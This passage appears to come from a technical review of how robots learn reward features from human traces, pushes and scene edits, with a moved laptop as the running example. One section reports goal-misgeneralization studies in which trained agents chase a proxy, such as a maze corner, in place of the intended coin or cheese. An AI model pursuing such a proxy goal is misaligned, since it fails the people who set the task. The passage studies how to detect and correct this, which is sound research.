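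The experiment also left out the vase. It showed that varied positions can separate a laptop from the spot beneath it, but it did not test a second object that accompanied the laptop, as the cup did in the test by Ngui and colleagues.

### Why more inputs made the moved laptop harder

The researchers first wanted to give the network both positions and orientations, 36 numbers in all. This did little harm to the features for the table, coffee, laptop and space between objects, but it made proxemics and the test laptop location significantly worse.

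Bobu and colleagues attribute this to spurious correlations among redundant inputs. An arm that reaches further out usually also turns its hand, so a network can use the hand's orientation in place of its distance from the laptop. As long as the laptop stays in place, that network may still be roughly right. When the laptop is somewhere else, the same orientation corresponds to a different distance. This would explain why the extra inputs spoiled the feature for the moved laptop but not for the fixed one, although the researchers did not test this explanation.

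The full description of the arm has 97 numbers, including the angle and orientation of every joint. In principle, the seven angles and the objects' coordinates contain the same information, but the network learned better when the program calculated the joint positions for it. The designer therefore has to choose inputs that help the network learn without including too many that it could use in place of the right one.

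The researchers also tried to automate this choice. Their program briefly trained one network on positions and another on orientations, using half of the traces, and kept the type of input that better predicted the other half. It chose correctly in about 85 per cent of the experiments. This solved the problem on average, but the results varied more because a wrong choice made the feature worse. The robot could instead ask the person whether the feature concerns position or orientation.

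This check needs traces from more than one arrangement, and it is most informative when all the traces from one arrangement are held back for testing.

### Comparison with learning the reward directly

Bobu and colleagues compared their method with deep inverse reinforcement learning, in which a network learns the reward from demonstrations without separate features. In each of three tasks, the robot knew two features and lacked a third (laptop, table or proxemics). Their method used traces to learn the missing feature, and then a correction. Deep inverse reinforcement learning had access to the known features and received demonstrations that the researchers had carefully varied. These demonstrations had about twice as many states as the traces.

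Learning the feature separately gave a more accurate reward in all three tasks, whatever the amount of data. It also led to better paths between 100 random start-goal pairs. Its results improved steadily with more traces, while more demonstrations did not reliably help the other method.

In a harder test, the robot started with no features, and the reward depended on one, two or three features. The researchers used up to 10 traces per feature and one to three demonstrations, while the rival method used up to 10, 20 or 30 demonstrations. With only the table feature to learn, both methods produced equally good paths. With two or three features, learning the features separately was better.

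None of these comparisons used the feature with the moved laptop. They show that traces help a robot judge hand positions it has not visited, but this advantage may or may not carry over to new object positions.

### Twelve people at a simulator

The pandemic prevented a study with the real arm, so twelve volunteers dragged a simulated one with a mouse. All had a technical background, and eleven were men. After an instruction video, a manual and ten minutes of practice, each gave ten traces for the table, laptop and proxemics features.

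The volunteers' features were much closer to the experts' than to untrained networks. The difference between volunteers and experts was not statistically significant (p = 0.096), but with twelve people this does not show that they taught equally well. When the robot lacked only one feature, a volunteer's version of it led to a more accurate reward than deep inverse reinforcement learning, even though that method used expert demonstrations on the real arm.

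The advantage disappeared when the robot had to build the whole reward from features that volunteers had taught. Combining several noisy features was not reliably better than learning the reward directly. Bobu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of judging three-dimensional distances on a flat screen, which some volunteers also complained about. They also point out that the method that learned the reward directly had better data. Still, an owner who wants to teach a robot everything from scratch cannot count on the benefit that the experts obtained.

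The study doesn't show whether ordinary people would think of moving the laptop. The researchers told the volunteers which feature to teach and never assigned the one that required several laptop positions. Afterwards the volunteers saw a picture of what the robot had learned, which tended to make them more confident that they had taught it well. With the objects in a single arrangement, a feature that follows the vase would produce the same reassuring picture as the correct one.

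### How much variation is enough

Experiments with game-playing agents suggest that varying an object's position in training can help. Langosco and colleagues found that agents learned to pursue the coin much more often when just 2 per cent of the training levels had it in a random place, and more variation helped further. In a maze game, however, they placed the goal at random within a region in one corner, and the agents kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large. More encouragingly, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a different paper, replicated the coin game and reported that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

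A few unusual positions, or a fairly narrow range, can therefore be enough, but the maze shows that this is not guaranteed. The percentages also do not carry over to a person teaching a robot at a table. A computer can generate game levels very easily, whereas 2 per cent of a person's 20 traces is less than half a trace.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why rare exceptions may not be enough. Suppose an agent should go to the cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the corner in 99 per cent of mazes. If the best possible score is 1, an agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.02 of the best average can therefore produce this agent. The researchers prove that this is possible whenever the share of layouts that distinguish the two goals is no larger than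 the error allowed in training.

Their remedy is to train in the layouts where the current agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. If the agent ignores the cheese, these are the mazes with the cheese away from the corner. They prove that an agent trained nearly perfectly in this way stays close to the best score under any mixture of the available layouts. In their experiments, practical versions of the method were more robust than training on random layouts, though they sometimes still failed. The lesson for feature traces is to spread them evenly over the arrangements. If only one trace in 20 comes from a new arrangement, that trace supplies about 5 per cent of the ordered pairs, and training may leave errors on those pairs uncorrected.

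In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) apply a similar idea to teaching by people. They consider random variation wasteful when a person has to give every demonstration. Before each one, their program looks for the environment in which the robot's best plan would have the largest expected loss, given what the robot is unsure of.

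In the laptop example, suppose the robot considers the laptop, vase and spot candidates equally likely. With nothing moved, all three lead to the same path, so the expected loss is zero and another lesson there has no value. If only the laptop has moved, suppose the robot must carry the cup over either the laptop or the vase, with a loss of 5 if it chooses the wrong one. The route over the laptop is wrong under one of the three candidates, for an expected loss of about 1.7, and the route over the vase is wrong under the other two, for about 3.3. Even the better route has an expected loss above zero, so the program would ask for a lesson in this arrangement.

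Kleine Buening and colleagues mention that moving objects is an easy way to create a new environment, but their theory concerns changed dynamics. To apply it to a laptop, a programmer would have to include the objects' positions in the state and list the candidate positions in advance.

### Choosing what to move

A person at home can skip the calculation, but needs to move every object that might be somewhere else when the robot works. The laptop, the vase and the cups should each move at least once during teaching, even if the person does not care about some of them. As the previous section showed, an error involving the vase can remain hidden until the vase moves. A built-in sink can stay in place, because although the robot may confuse the sink with its location, this does no harm unless someone refits the kitchen.

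Moving one object at a time is easy to keep track of but takes many arrangements. Moving everything at once is quicker, provided the objects' positions relative to each other also change. If a cup always stands 20 centimetres to the right of the laptop, a feature that follows a point 20 centimetres to the left of the cup will fit every trace. Some moves should be short, so that traces from the laptop's new position end above its old one or above a neighbouring object. Others should take the laptop to the far parts of the table, because the network is least reliable beyond the positions it was trained on.

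The number of traces limits how many arrangements are worthwhile. Suppose someone has the patience for ten traces and divides them equally among five arrangements. Of the 45 pairs of starts, 40 then connect different arrangements, and the robot needs such pairs to learn that the feature follows the laptop. But each arrangement gets only two traces, which leave most directions around the laptop untaught. The person should therefore choose new directions after each rearrangement instead of repeating the same two.

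The researchers doubled the number of traces for the moved laptop, which avoids this compromise but makes teaching that feature take twice as long. Rearranging the objects five times adds little time on a table with a laptop and a vase, but considerably more on a crowded kitchen counter.

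## Moving the objects instead of the robot

Rearranging the table between lessons gives the robot more varied evidence, but within each lesson the person still moves only the arm. Every arm movement changes the hand's position relative to everything in the room. Ngui and colleagues add lessons in which the robot repeats the same motion while the person moves an object until the motion becomes acceptable. They call such a change to the scene an environment edit. Their program, FERRET, learns features from both environment edits and arm movements.

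### What a push and an edit each change

Suppose the laptop and the vase again stand together at (0.40, 0.00), and the end effector is at (0.40, 0.10). The person can push the hand 20 centimetres further from the laptop. Alternatively, they can leave the hand where it is and slide the laptop 20 centimetres the other way, out from under the vase. The hand's position relative to the three candidates is then:

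| | Laptop | Vase | Original spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (0, 0.10) | (0, 0.10) | (0, 0.10) |
| After the push | (0, 0.30) | (0, 0.30) | (0, 0.30) |
| After the edit | (0, 0.30) | (0, 0.10) | (0, 0.10) |

With a radius of 0.3 metres, the push lowers all three candidate features from 0.2 to 0. The edit lowers the laptop candidate but leaves the vase and spot candidates unchanged, so those two cannot explain why the person finds the second state better.

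If a feature depends only on the hand's position relative to the laptop, the push and the edit are equivalent. Moving the hand to (0.40, 0.30) and moving the laptop to (0.40, −0.20) both produce the relative position (0, 0.30). An edit can therefore teach such a feature about places the hand never visited.

During an edit, each new position of the laptop is a new arrangement, so the ordering loss directly compares different arrangements rather than states within a single arrangement.

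The person has to move the laptop without moving the vase, and even then the edit shows only which object matters. Sliding the laptop away from the hand may also move it away from the vase or towards the table edge, and the person may have intended either of those changes.

An older remedy for ambiguous pushes is to update only the feature that changed most. Losey and colleagues tested it in a simulation with a person who wanted the cup lower but also tended to pull it towards their own body. The person had to correct the robot for an average of 5.24 time steps when it updated every weight and 3.56 when it updated only one. In a study with twelve people and a real arm, updating only one weight improved learning when both the cup's angle and its height were wrong. When only the height was wrong, the robot learned the angle better but the height worse. The rule also requires one feature to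 change more than the others, but a push changes the laptop and vase features equally while the two objects stand together.

People cannot express some preferences by pushing the robot. If a person wants a cup on the table to stand further from the laptop, moving the robot's empty arm does not change the distance between the two objects. Edits to the arrangement cannot teach preferences about the robot's speed or posture, because they leave both unchanged. Ngui and colleagues therefore treat the two kinds of lesson as complementary.

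They collect both kinds in extended reality, which places a person in a virtual scene or adds virtual objects to a real one. The person can hold a virtual cup over a virtual laptop without risk, and can replace an empty cup with a full one to show that the contents matter.

### A score for each object

The baseline, Feature Expansive Reward Learning, gives its network the coordinates of the robot and the objects as separate numbers. FERRET's relational model instead makes one list of numbers, called a relation vector, for each object. The vector contains:

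- the end effector's position relative to the object
- its distance from the object's centre
- its signed distance from the object's footprint, the area the object covers
- the object's type, such as laptop, cup or vase
- the object's attributes, such as open, fragile or hot
- the attributes of whatever the robot is carrying

A network with three layers turns each vector into a score. It uses the same weights for every object, so it can treat a laptop differently from a vase in the same place only because their types or attributes differ. The program then pools the scores:

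φ(x) = softplus(τ log Σ exp(g(r_o) / τ))

r_o is the relation vector of object o, g is the network, and the sum runs over all objects. The temperature τ, which Ngui and colleagues set to 0.5, determines how closely the pooled score follows the highest single score. The softplus function, log(1 + exp z), makes the result positive. A final step rescales the values to between 0 and 1.

Suppose the hand is close to the laptop, and the network gives the laptop a score of 2 and the vase a score of −2. The pooled score is 2.00, almost exactly the laptop's score, and softplus turns it into 2.13. An ordinary average would have been 0, because the harmless vase's score would have cancelled the laptop's. If the hand moves away and both scores are −2, the softplus output is 0.18. Adding a second laptop with a score of 2 to the first case raises the pooled score only to 2.35. The formula works for any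 number of objects, in any order.

### Two models that work out the relations themselves

The relational model handles one object at a time, so it cannot represent a preference about an open cup standing next to a laptop. Ngui and colleagues therefore also built graph models, in which a network computes the relations from the geometry of the scene. A graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by links. The end effector has one node, and each object has nine, one at its centre and eight at its corners, so a scene with just a laptop and a vase has 19 nodes.

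Each node starts with a list of numbers based on its type and attributes. Links run from the corners to the centre of their object, between the centres of different objects, and from every node to the end effector. Each link carries the relative position of its two nodes and the logarithm of their distance. In each round, the network computes a message for every link and uses the incoming messages to update the nodes. After the last round, another network calculates the feature from the end effector's numbers.

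The Graph version divides all relative positions by the same fixed number and runs two rounds. In the first round, the laptop's node can receive information about a cup beside it, and in the second it can pass this on to the end effector. However, large or distant objects can dominate the calculation.

SoftGraph limits their influence by dividing each relative position p by a constant plus its own length:

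p / (c + |p|)

If c were half a metre, an object 5 centimetres away would give a vector of length 0.09, and one 5 metres away would give 0.91. The length never reaches 1. SoftGraph runs only one round, which restricts it to pairs of objects.

### Three tests with a laptop

Ngui and colleagues generated the traces themselves and varied their number. For each number, they trained every model with five random seeds, which set the random choices made during training. They compared the learned feature with the true one in three ways. The mean squared error measures how far apart the values are. Spearman correlation measures whether the two features rank states in the same order. The area under the precision-recall curve measures how well the learned feature picks out dangerous states without raising false alarms. They defined dangerous states as those with a value of at least 0.4.

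In the simplest test, the robot had to avoid passing over a laptop. All the models learned this from arm movements, although Graph needed more traces. With environment edits, only the relational model learned much the same feature as it had from arm movements. The two graph models marked a far wider region around the laptop as dangerous, and the baseline marked only small patches directly above it.

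If the region is too wide, the arm takes unnecessary detours, and on a crowded table it may find no acceptable path. As with other wrong features, changing the feature's weight in the cost function does not fix this.

Ngui and colleagues attribute the baseline's failure to inputs that contain too little information about the scene. But those inputs include the positions of the objects, and Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues had trained a network on such coordinates to follow a laptop to a new position. The fixed motion may be a better explanation, because the hand covers only one path during an edit and a network with separate coordinates learns little about what happens when the hand leaves that path. A laptop that never moves causes the reverse problem. The relational model avoids the baseline's problem because it treats a movement of the laptop as a movement of the hand.

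The second test resembles the vase example. A cup that the robot did not need to avoid stood next to the laptop, and the laptop was somewhere else for the final measurement. None of the models learned from arm movements that the laptop was the object to avoid. They all gave high values to the area where the laptop and the cup had first stood. The relational model failed too, so using relative positions was not enough by itself.

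With edits that moved the laptop away from the cup, the relational model learned a feature close to the true one. The graph models again marked too wide a region, and the baseline still failed to connect the feature with the laptop. The paper mentions only one initial arrangement for the arm movements, so the test doesn't show whether edits are better than arm movements taught in several arrangements.

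The last test concerned an attribute of the cup, since the robot had to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open one. Ngui and colleagues provided arm movements with an open cup and an equal number of "no preference" traces with a closed cup. For the closed-cup traces, they changed the loss so that all states along a trace should have the same value. The baseline receives no attributes, so it learned the same feature for both cups. The graph models came close to zero error with the closed cup, and Ngui and colleagues suggest that such models may be better at learning how a feature depends on attributes. Because this test used no environment edits, it supports using richer inputs rather than teaching through edits.

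### What the method requires

A designer must list the object types and attributes in advance, and this list limits what a person can teach. Suppose an owner worries about a work laptop but not an old one kept for recipes. If both have the type "laptop" and the same attributes, the relational model gives them the same score at the same distance, however many edits the owner makes. The robot must also recognise each object and know where it is.

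Nobody has yet tested whether ordinary users can teach a robot by editing the scene. The researchers knew which object mattered and moved it. An owner may find it natural to slide a laptop out of the way, but may also put away the cup at the same time, which would make the edit ambiguous again. Ngui and colleagues plan to study how people choose between correcting the robot and correcting the scene.

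They also suggest edits that stop exactly where the motion becomes acceptable. Such an edit might show how much extra movement the person would accept to keep the laptop safe, and so help set the weight in the cost. They have not tested this. Their three measures evaluate only the feature, so it is also unknown how edits affect the paths the robot chooses.

### Preferences that belong to a place

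Sometimes a person corrects the robot because of a fixed location, such as the end of the table where a child usually sits. Suppose the laptop happens to be there when the person pushes the coffee away to protect the child. A model that receives only positions relative to the laptop and other movable objects can only link the push to one of those objects. If it links the push to the laptop and the laptop is then moved, the robot will avoid the laptop's new position and carry hot coffee past the child's seat.

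Two of the features that Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues taught, height above the table and keeping the cup upright, do not depend on a movable object either. The relational model could learn height if the table were one of its objects, but it could not learn to keep the cup upright because the relation vector does not include the hand's orientation.

Including the table also means the network can again tie the feature to a fixed spot, because the table stays in place and a position relative to it is also a position in the room. Ngui and colleagues warn that a graph model may use a large object in this way, and they designed SoftGraph to make this less likely. For the child's end of the table, however, the robot should learn a fixed spot.

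In *Learning from Physical Human Feedback*, Shek, Su and colleagues (2022) explicitly assume that a correction concerns objects. In their method, each object attracts or repels the robot, and a single push adjusts a few numbers that describe this effect for each object. They call such corrections a special but common case, which excludes preferences about timing, for example. Their method would also have trouble with the vase, because if the vase and the laptop are similar in size and stand in the same place, a push doesn't indicate which object's numbers should change more.

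In research on copying movements, a program can keep both possibilities open by describing each demonstration from several viewpoints, called reference frames. In *Generalizing Robot Imitation Learning with Invariant Hidden Semi-Markov Models* (2018), the user can attach frames to objects, tools or locations. The child's end of the table could therefore have its own frame, in addition to the laptop's.

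von Hartz, Welschehold and colleagues (2024), in *The Art of Imitation*, select the relevant frames automatically by checking in which of them the demonstrations agree most closely. For each frame, their program calculates the precision, which in one dimension is 1 divided by the variance, and then that frame's share of the total. Suppose a person demonstrates a movement with the laptop in several places. If the hand's position at a certain moment varies by 1 centimetre relative to the laptop and by 20 centimetres relative to the table, the precisions are 10,000 and 25, and the laptop's share is 99.8 per cent. If the laptop never moves, both frames have the same variance and each gets half, so this method also needs more than one arrangement.

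In a simulated task, a robot had to place cups among other objects. After five demonstrations, it succeeded in 75 per cent of attempts when the program selected frames separately for each stage, and in 3 per cent when the program used every frame. But the program learns movements rather than a cost function. A demonstration that avoids a laptop may pass it at any safe distance, so the hand's position in the laptop's frame may vary between demonstrations even if the laptop is the reason for the detour.

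Editing the environment can help a person decide which kind of preference to teach. If they still find the coffee's path unacceptable after every movable object has been removed from the table, they object to the place or the motion itself and should correct the arm.

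## Noticing at work that a feature no longer fits

Even a carefully taught robot will sooner or later work in an arrangement that its training did not cover. Suppose someone has moved the laptop, but the robot's laptop feature still has high values around the old spot. Nothing signals a fault, because every feature still returns a number and the planner still finds a lowest-cost path. The first evidence usually comes when a person pushes the arm. The robot then has to determine whether its existing features can explain the push, in which case new weights will help, or whether the features themselves need to change.

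In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) proposed a way to decide this from the push alone. They assume that people do not waste effort, so someone who wants the cup lower presses it down. If a person pushes hard sideways and the cup happens to sink a little, a much lighter downward push would have lowered it just as far, so height was probably not the reason for the push.

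### The smallest push with the same effect

The robot measures a push as a list of torques, the turning forces on its joints, written u_H. The sum of their squares, ‖u_H‖², stands for the person's effort. The robot bends its planned path ξ_R according to the push, adds up the features along the bent path ξ_H, and searches for the smallest push that would have produced the same sums:

minimise ‖u‖² subject to Φ(ξ_R + μA⁻¹U) = Φ(ξ_H)

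U equals u at the moment of the push and zero at all other times. The matrix A sets how the bend spreads along the path, and μ sets its size. The solution is called u*.

The confidence β comes from the noisily rational model, with effort added to the cost at a rate λ. Estimating β and the weights together would take too long while the arm is moving. Bobu and colleagues therefore assume that the person first chooses the feature sums they want and then a push that achieves them. All the pushes that achieve those sums have the same feature cost, which cancels out of the probability and leaves only the effort. After an approximation of the denominator around u*, the logarithm of the likelihood is, apart from a constant,

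(k/2) log β − βλ(‖u_H‖² − ‖u*‖²)

where k is the number of torques in a push. The first term rises with β and the second falls, and their sum is greatest at

β = k / (2λ(‖u_H‖² − ‖u*‖²))

This is the formula in the full version that Bobu and colleagues published in 2020. The 2018 paper left out λ.

For an illustration, take an arm with seven joints, λ = 0.5 and a push of squared size 4. The confidence then depends on how much of the push a feature needs:

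| Push | Feature tested | Squared size of u* | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Away from the laptop, slightly crooked | Laptop, still correct | 3.5 | 14 |
| Half away from the laptop, half down | Laptop, still correct | 2 | 3.5 |
| Away from the moved laptop, lifting the cup a little | Height above the table | 0.5 | 2 |
| Away from the moved laptop | Laptop, still tied to the old spot | 0 | 1.75 |

In the last row, the outdated feature adds up to zero on both paths. Not pushing would have had the same effect on the feature, so u* is zero and β is as low as it can be for a push of this strength.

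That lower limit depends on how hard the person pushes. A gentle push of squared size 1 has a β of 7 even if no feature explains any of it. That is twice the β of the hard push in the second row, even though the feature explains half of that push. A robot calibrated on people who push firmly could therefore fail to notice the same problem when someone pushes gently.

### Smaller steps and an alarm

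The robot needs to know which values of β count as low. Bobu and colleagues told people what to correct and recorded their pushes, so they knew whether a given set of features could explain each push. They fitted one chi-squared distribution, which covers only positive numbers, to the values of β from explained pushes and another to those from unexplained pushes. They fitted a separate pair of distributions for each feature, because people often change several features by accident.

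When a new push arrives, the robot compares the heights of the two curves at its β. Suppose values near 14 are nine times as common among explained pushes. If the robot considers both kinds equally likely beforehand, the probability that the features explain this push is 0.9. The weight update from the first section then shrinks by a factor s:

θ_new = θ − α · s · [Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)]

The factor s combines this probability with a second comparison, between how well the new feature sums fit the cost and how well they fit random variation around the planned path. If they fit both equally well, s is 0.9, and the earlier push that raised the laptop weight from 1 to 1.2 would raise it to 1.18 instead. If s were 0.1, the push would raise the weight only to 1.02.

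When the laptop has moved, the factor s mainly reduces unintended changes to the other weights. In the earlier example of a push that also lifted the cup, the table weight fell from 1 to 0.9. With s at 0.1, it falls only to 0.99.

The robot needs a threshold to turn a gradual factor into a warning that something is wrong. For demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues suggest reporting a problem when the most probable β is below a threshold under every set of weights, and calibrating that threshold with a few simulated paths. For pushes, a natural threshold is the value of β at which the two fitted curves make both explanations equally probable. Lourenço and colleagues tune their threshold offline and suggest requiring more confidence where safety is critical. An operator has a similar choice, weighing unnecessary questions from false alarms against the possible loss of a laptop if a problem is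 missed.

A threshold cannot be copied from one robot to another. Doubling λ halves every β, which is harmless as long as the calibration used the same λ. If the assumed spread of the random variation is very large or very small, the robot learns fully from every push. Bobu and colleagues could not automate this calibration.

They also discuss what a robot should do after a push it cannot explain. A robot working together with a person may stop and ask, while one that assists someone by doing a task of its own may ignore the push. If a laptop has moved, ignoring the push is the worse choice because, although the weights stay intact, the robot keeps carrying the coffee over the keyboard.

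### What the experiments measured

The 2018 and 2020 papers report the same two experiments on corrections, with identical statistics, so they count as one body of evidence. In the first experiment, 12 people each pushed a robot arm with seven joints while it carried a cup along a fixed path. The researchers told them to change the cup's distance from the table, its distance from the person, or its angle. The robot did not learn during the trials. Afterwards, the researchers calculated β for robots with different subsets of these features, so one subset might explain a push that another might not.

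β was significantly higher for explained pushes than for unexplained ones (p = 0.0017). It was close to zero for unexplained pushes, but varied widely for explained ones because some people pushed more skilfully than others. Even unexplained pushes noticeably changed the features the robot knew, and the ordinary rule would have learned from that change.

In the second experiment, the robot learned from the corrections of another 12 people, ten of them with a technical background. They pushed the arm when it carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. The robot had the relevant feature in two of the four tasks and lacked it in the others. Each person worked with both a robot that treated every push as equally reliable and one that estimated β, without knowing how either worked.

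When the robot lacked the feature, estimating β brought the feature sums of its actual path significantly closer to those of the ideal path (p = 0.001). Its weights also shifted around less (p = 0.0025). When the robot had the feature, neither measure differed significantly between the methods, so estimating β did no detectable harm. Participants agreed that the robot learned fewer things they had not intended when it estimated β (p = 0.0046). They did not rate it as better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted, which fits a method that prevents wrong learning but does not supply the missing feature.

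Neither paper reports what percentage of unintended learning the method prevented. The results show that the method reduced it in tasks with two or three features. They also concern features that were missing altogether, because the objects stayed in the same places throughout the second experiment. Lourenço and colleagues did apply the estimate to a moved laptop, in a simulation where the user pushed the arm with a cursor. A push near the vase, which had not moved, produced high confidence and increased the weight on the vase feature, while a push near the laptop's new position produced low confidence. These are single examples, so the rates of missed and false alarms for moved objects are unknown.

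### When the wrong feature explains the push

A short move can be harder to notice than a long one. Suppose the laptop moves 20 centimetres, from (0.40, 0.00) to (0.20, 0.00), and the robot carries the cup through (0.30, 0.10), between the two positions. The person pushes the cup to (0.30, 0.30), away from both positions. The outdated feature falls from 0.16 to 0, exactly as a correct one would. The smallest push with the same effect would have been only slightly smaller, so the confidence is high and the weight of the outdated feature rises.

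The robot's next path makes a wider curve centred on the laptop's old position, so to the operator the correction seems to have worked. On the laptop's far side, at (0.00, 0.00), the cup is 20 centimetres from the laptop and 40 from the old position, so the outdated feature returns 0 and does not make the robot keep away. Sending the cup past that side after a correction would reveal the error. If the laptop had moved more than 60 centimetres, the regions around its old and new positions would not overlap, and a push near the laptop would normally have led to low confidence.

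In 2020, Bobu and colleagues observed this kind of error when a robot learned from demonstrations. They asked 12 people to guide the arm from a shelf to the table while keeping the coffee away from their own bodies. The robot had no feature for the distance to a person, so its confidence should have been low. It was low from one starting position. From another, some paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and after one of these the robot was confident that the person cared only about the laptop. Its confidence fell when it considered all 12 demonstrations together, because other people had not avoided the laptop.

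The researchers consider this the most serious limitation of their method, and it grows with the number of features. A person can push an arm with seven joints in seven independent ways. If the robot has seven features that each respond to a different combination of these movements, then for small pushes only the person's own push reproduces all seven changes. The smallest push that explains the changes is then the actual one, and β has no upper limit, whatever the person had in mind. Testing each feature separately, as Bobu and colleagues do, avoids this extreme, but every additional feature adds another chance of an accidental match. A robot that has collected several outdated laptop features is therefore worse at noticing that none of them is right.

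### When nobody pushes

The robot needs a person to push its arm before it can estimate whether its features still fit. Lourenço and colleagues have their robot plan with its old features in a new arrangement and assume that the features are fine if no one corrects it. That is reasonable when an attentive person is beside the arm. But if the robot carries coffee over a laptop in an empty kitchen, no one corrects it, and its record looks the same as if it had made no mistake.

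Having someone in the room does not fully solve this. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), a study in which 60 people supervised a robot picking up and placing objects, lists assumptions behind learning from corrections, including that people intervene only when the robot departs significantly from what they want and that they can predict accurately whether a correction is necessary. If the first assumption holds, small errors go uncorrected, such as a detour that passes the laptop at 25 centimetres instead of 30. If the second fails, a person may wait because the arm looks as if it will turn away in time.

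A robot that tracks its surroundings can also use the movement of objects as a warning. Before planning a path, the robot in Lourenço and colleagues' simulation calculates how far each object has moved, but it uses these distances only after an unexplained push. An operator could also use them to decide when someone should watch the first few runs.

### Clumsy pushes

A low β can also mean that the features are right and the person pushed badly. Someone who reaches across the table to move the cup away from the laptop may also twist the robot arm's wrist and press on its elbow. Most of that effort doesn't change the laptop feature, so the robot infers that the person was correcting something else. Bobu and colleagues state that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people push, and Lourenço and colleagues leave the same problem to future work.

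The operator sees an alarm about a feature that works, or an arm that yields when pushed and then returns to nearly the same route. It is better to repeat the correction before teaching a new feature, which would add a duplicate. If the cause was clumsiness, some of the repeated pushes should be cleaner and produce a high confidence β, but β should stay low if the feature is outdated and the laptop is far from its old place.

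The demonstrations from 2020 support repeating the lesson. Twelve people showed the robot how to avoid the laptop, which was a feature it already had. Ten of their paths led to high confidence in the right weights, while the other two came too close to the laptop. The robot still found the right weights from all 12 paths combined, although the most probable β was about 1, compared with 100 for a single good path.

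A robot can score a sensible demonstration as clumsy. The robot's table feature added up the cup's distance from the table along the whole path, so the ideal movement by that measure was to drop the cup to the tabletop immediately and slide it just above the surface. Most participants lowered it gradually. One such demonstration did not clearly identify the table feature as the source of the mismatch, but all 12 together did. More demonstrations helped because the feature differed only slightly from what people had in mind.

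### Pushes that change two things

In the second row of the table above, the person wants the cup both lower and further from the laptop, so they push diagonally. The robot has correct features for height and distance from the laptop. When tested separately, each feature explains half of the squared effort and has a β of 3.5, which may be low enough to cause a false alarm. A joint test avoids this because the two features together explain the push completely, but it also makes it easier for wrong features to explain a push.

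The previous section's rule, to update only the feature that changed most, comes from a 2018 paper by Bajcsy, Losey and their co-authors. Losey and colleagues explain that it is a shortcut. In principle, the robot should calculate how changing each weight in turn would alter its path, then choose the feature whose predicted change best matches the push, but this takes too long during a movement. Before using the shortcut, they put all features on a common scale.

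The one-feature rule had a mixed effect on accuracy, but it made teaching smoother for the study's 12 participants, who knew which rule the robot was using. In both tasks, the robot changed the angle weight and the height weight in the wrong direction less often. Participants also reported having to undo fewer of their own corrections. The total force and the time they spent pushing did not differ significantly.

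If an operator pushes diagonally under this rule, the robot will fix one aspect and leave the other. To fix both, the operator can give two separate pushes, one away from the laptop and one down. Separate pushes also suit the diagnosis that Lourenço and colleagues carry out after an alarm, which assumes that each correction concerns a single feature.

However, the rule does not protect against an outdated feature. When a push away from the moved laptop also lifts the cup, height changes the most, so the robot updates height's weight. The third row of the table shows why the robot still needs the confidence estimate. Height explains little of the push and has a β of only 2.

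Separate pushes are hard to interpret because a later push may complete or repair an earlier one. Li and Canberk (2021), in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, interpret the whole sequence during the task. Their model allows for people who accept a smaller improvement now to improve the movement as a whole. In remote and in-person experiments, users conveyed what they wanted more effectively when the robot considered the sequence than when it treated each push alone or waited for the final path.

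People can also say what a push was for. QuickLAP, a method by Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, combines pushes with spoken or written comments. A language model infers from the comment which features matter and how the preference has shifted, and the robot uses this to interpret the push. If someone pushes diagonally and says "keep it away from the laptop", the robot can disregard the change in height. The comment would also be useful when the laptop has moved, because it refers to the laptop feature while the push leaves that feature at zero. A designer could treat this contradiction as a sign that the feature is tied to the wrong place.

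## Finding which object a feature follows, and moving the feature with it

When none of the robot's features explains a person's push in a new arrangement, the robot may lack a feature, or it may have the right feature in the wrong place. Lourenço and colleagues tell the two apart by recalculating the push as if it had happened where the moved object used to stand. If a laptop was moved, for example, and the laptop feature would have explained the push at the old position, the feature belongs to the laptop and should move with it. If no feature would have explained the push there, the robot asks the person to teach a new one.

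### The algorithm step by step

1. The robot calculates how far each object has moved. The displacement Δ is the object's training position minus its present position, so adding Δ to the present position gives the old one.
2. The robot plans a path with its features as trained. If nobody pushes the arm, it leaves the features alone.
3. If somebody does push, the robot calculates the confidence β. When β is high, it changes only the weights.
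4. When β is low, the robot adds the displacement of a moved object to every point of the planned path and of the corrected path. Both paths now run past the place where the object used to stand.
5. For each feature, the robot adds up the values along the two shifted paths and calculates a second confidence, β_Δ.
6. If β_Δ is high, the robot attaches the feature to the moved object and shifts it to the object's new position.
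7. If β_Δ is low for every feature, the robot asks for lessons in a new one, which the person can give as feature traces, the method of Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues.
8. The robot calculates β again for the same push with its repaired features, updates the weights and plans the rest of the movement.

Suppose the laptop has moved from (0.40, 0.00) to (0.00, 0.40), so Δ is (0.40, −0.40). The cup passes the laptop at (0.10, 0.40), and the person pushes it to (0.20, 0.40). The laptop feature still has its high values around the laptop's old spot, so it returns 0 at both points. Adding Δ changes the points to (0.50, 0.00) and (0.60, 0.00), which are 10 and 20 centimetres from the old spot. The feature falls from 0.2 to 0.1 between them, so the push makes sense again as a move away from the laptop.

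The robot's network has learned values only for the training arrangement, so the robot shifts the paths rather than relying on the network's output for a new laptop position.

The second confidence has the same form as the first:

β_Δ = k / (2λ(‖u_H‖² − ‖u*_Δ‖²))

As before, u_H is the person's push, k the number of torques in it and λ the rate at which effort counts. The new quantity u*_Δ is the smallest push that would have changed the feature as much on the shifted path:

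minimise ‖u‖² subject to Φ(ξ_R + Δ + μA⁻¹U) = Φ(ξ_H + Δ)

### The numbers in the simulation

Lourenço and colleagues work through one push near a moved laptop, with a vase elsewhere on the table. The two features add up as follows:

| Path | Laptop feature | Vase feature |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | 0 | 0 |
| Corrected | 0 | 0 |
| Planned, shifted | 20.13 | 0 |
| Corrected, shifted | 18.6 | 0 |

The first two rows explain why β was low: neither feature changed.

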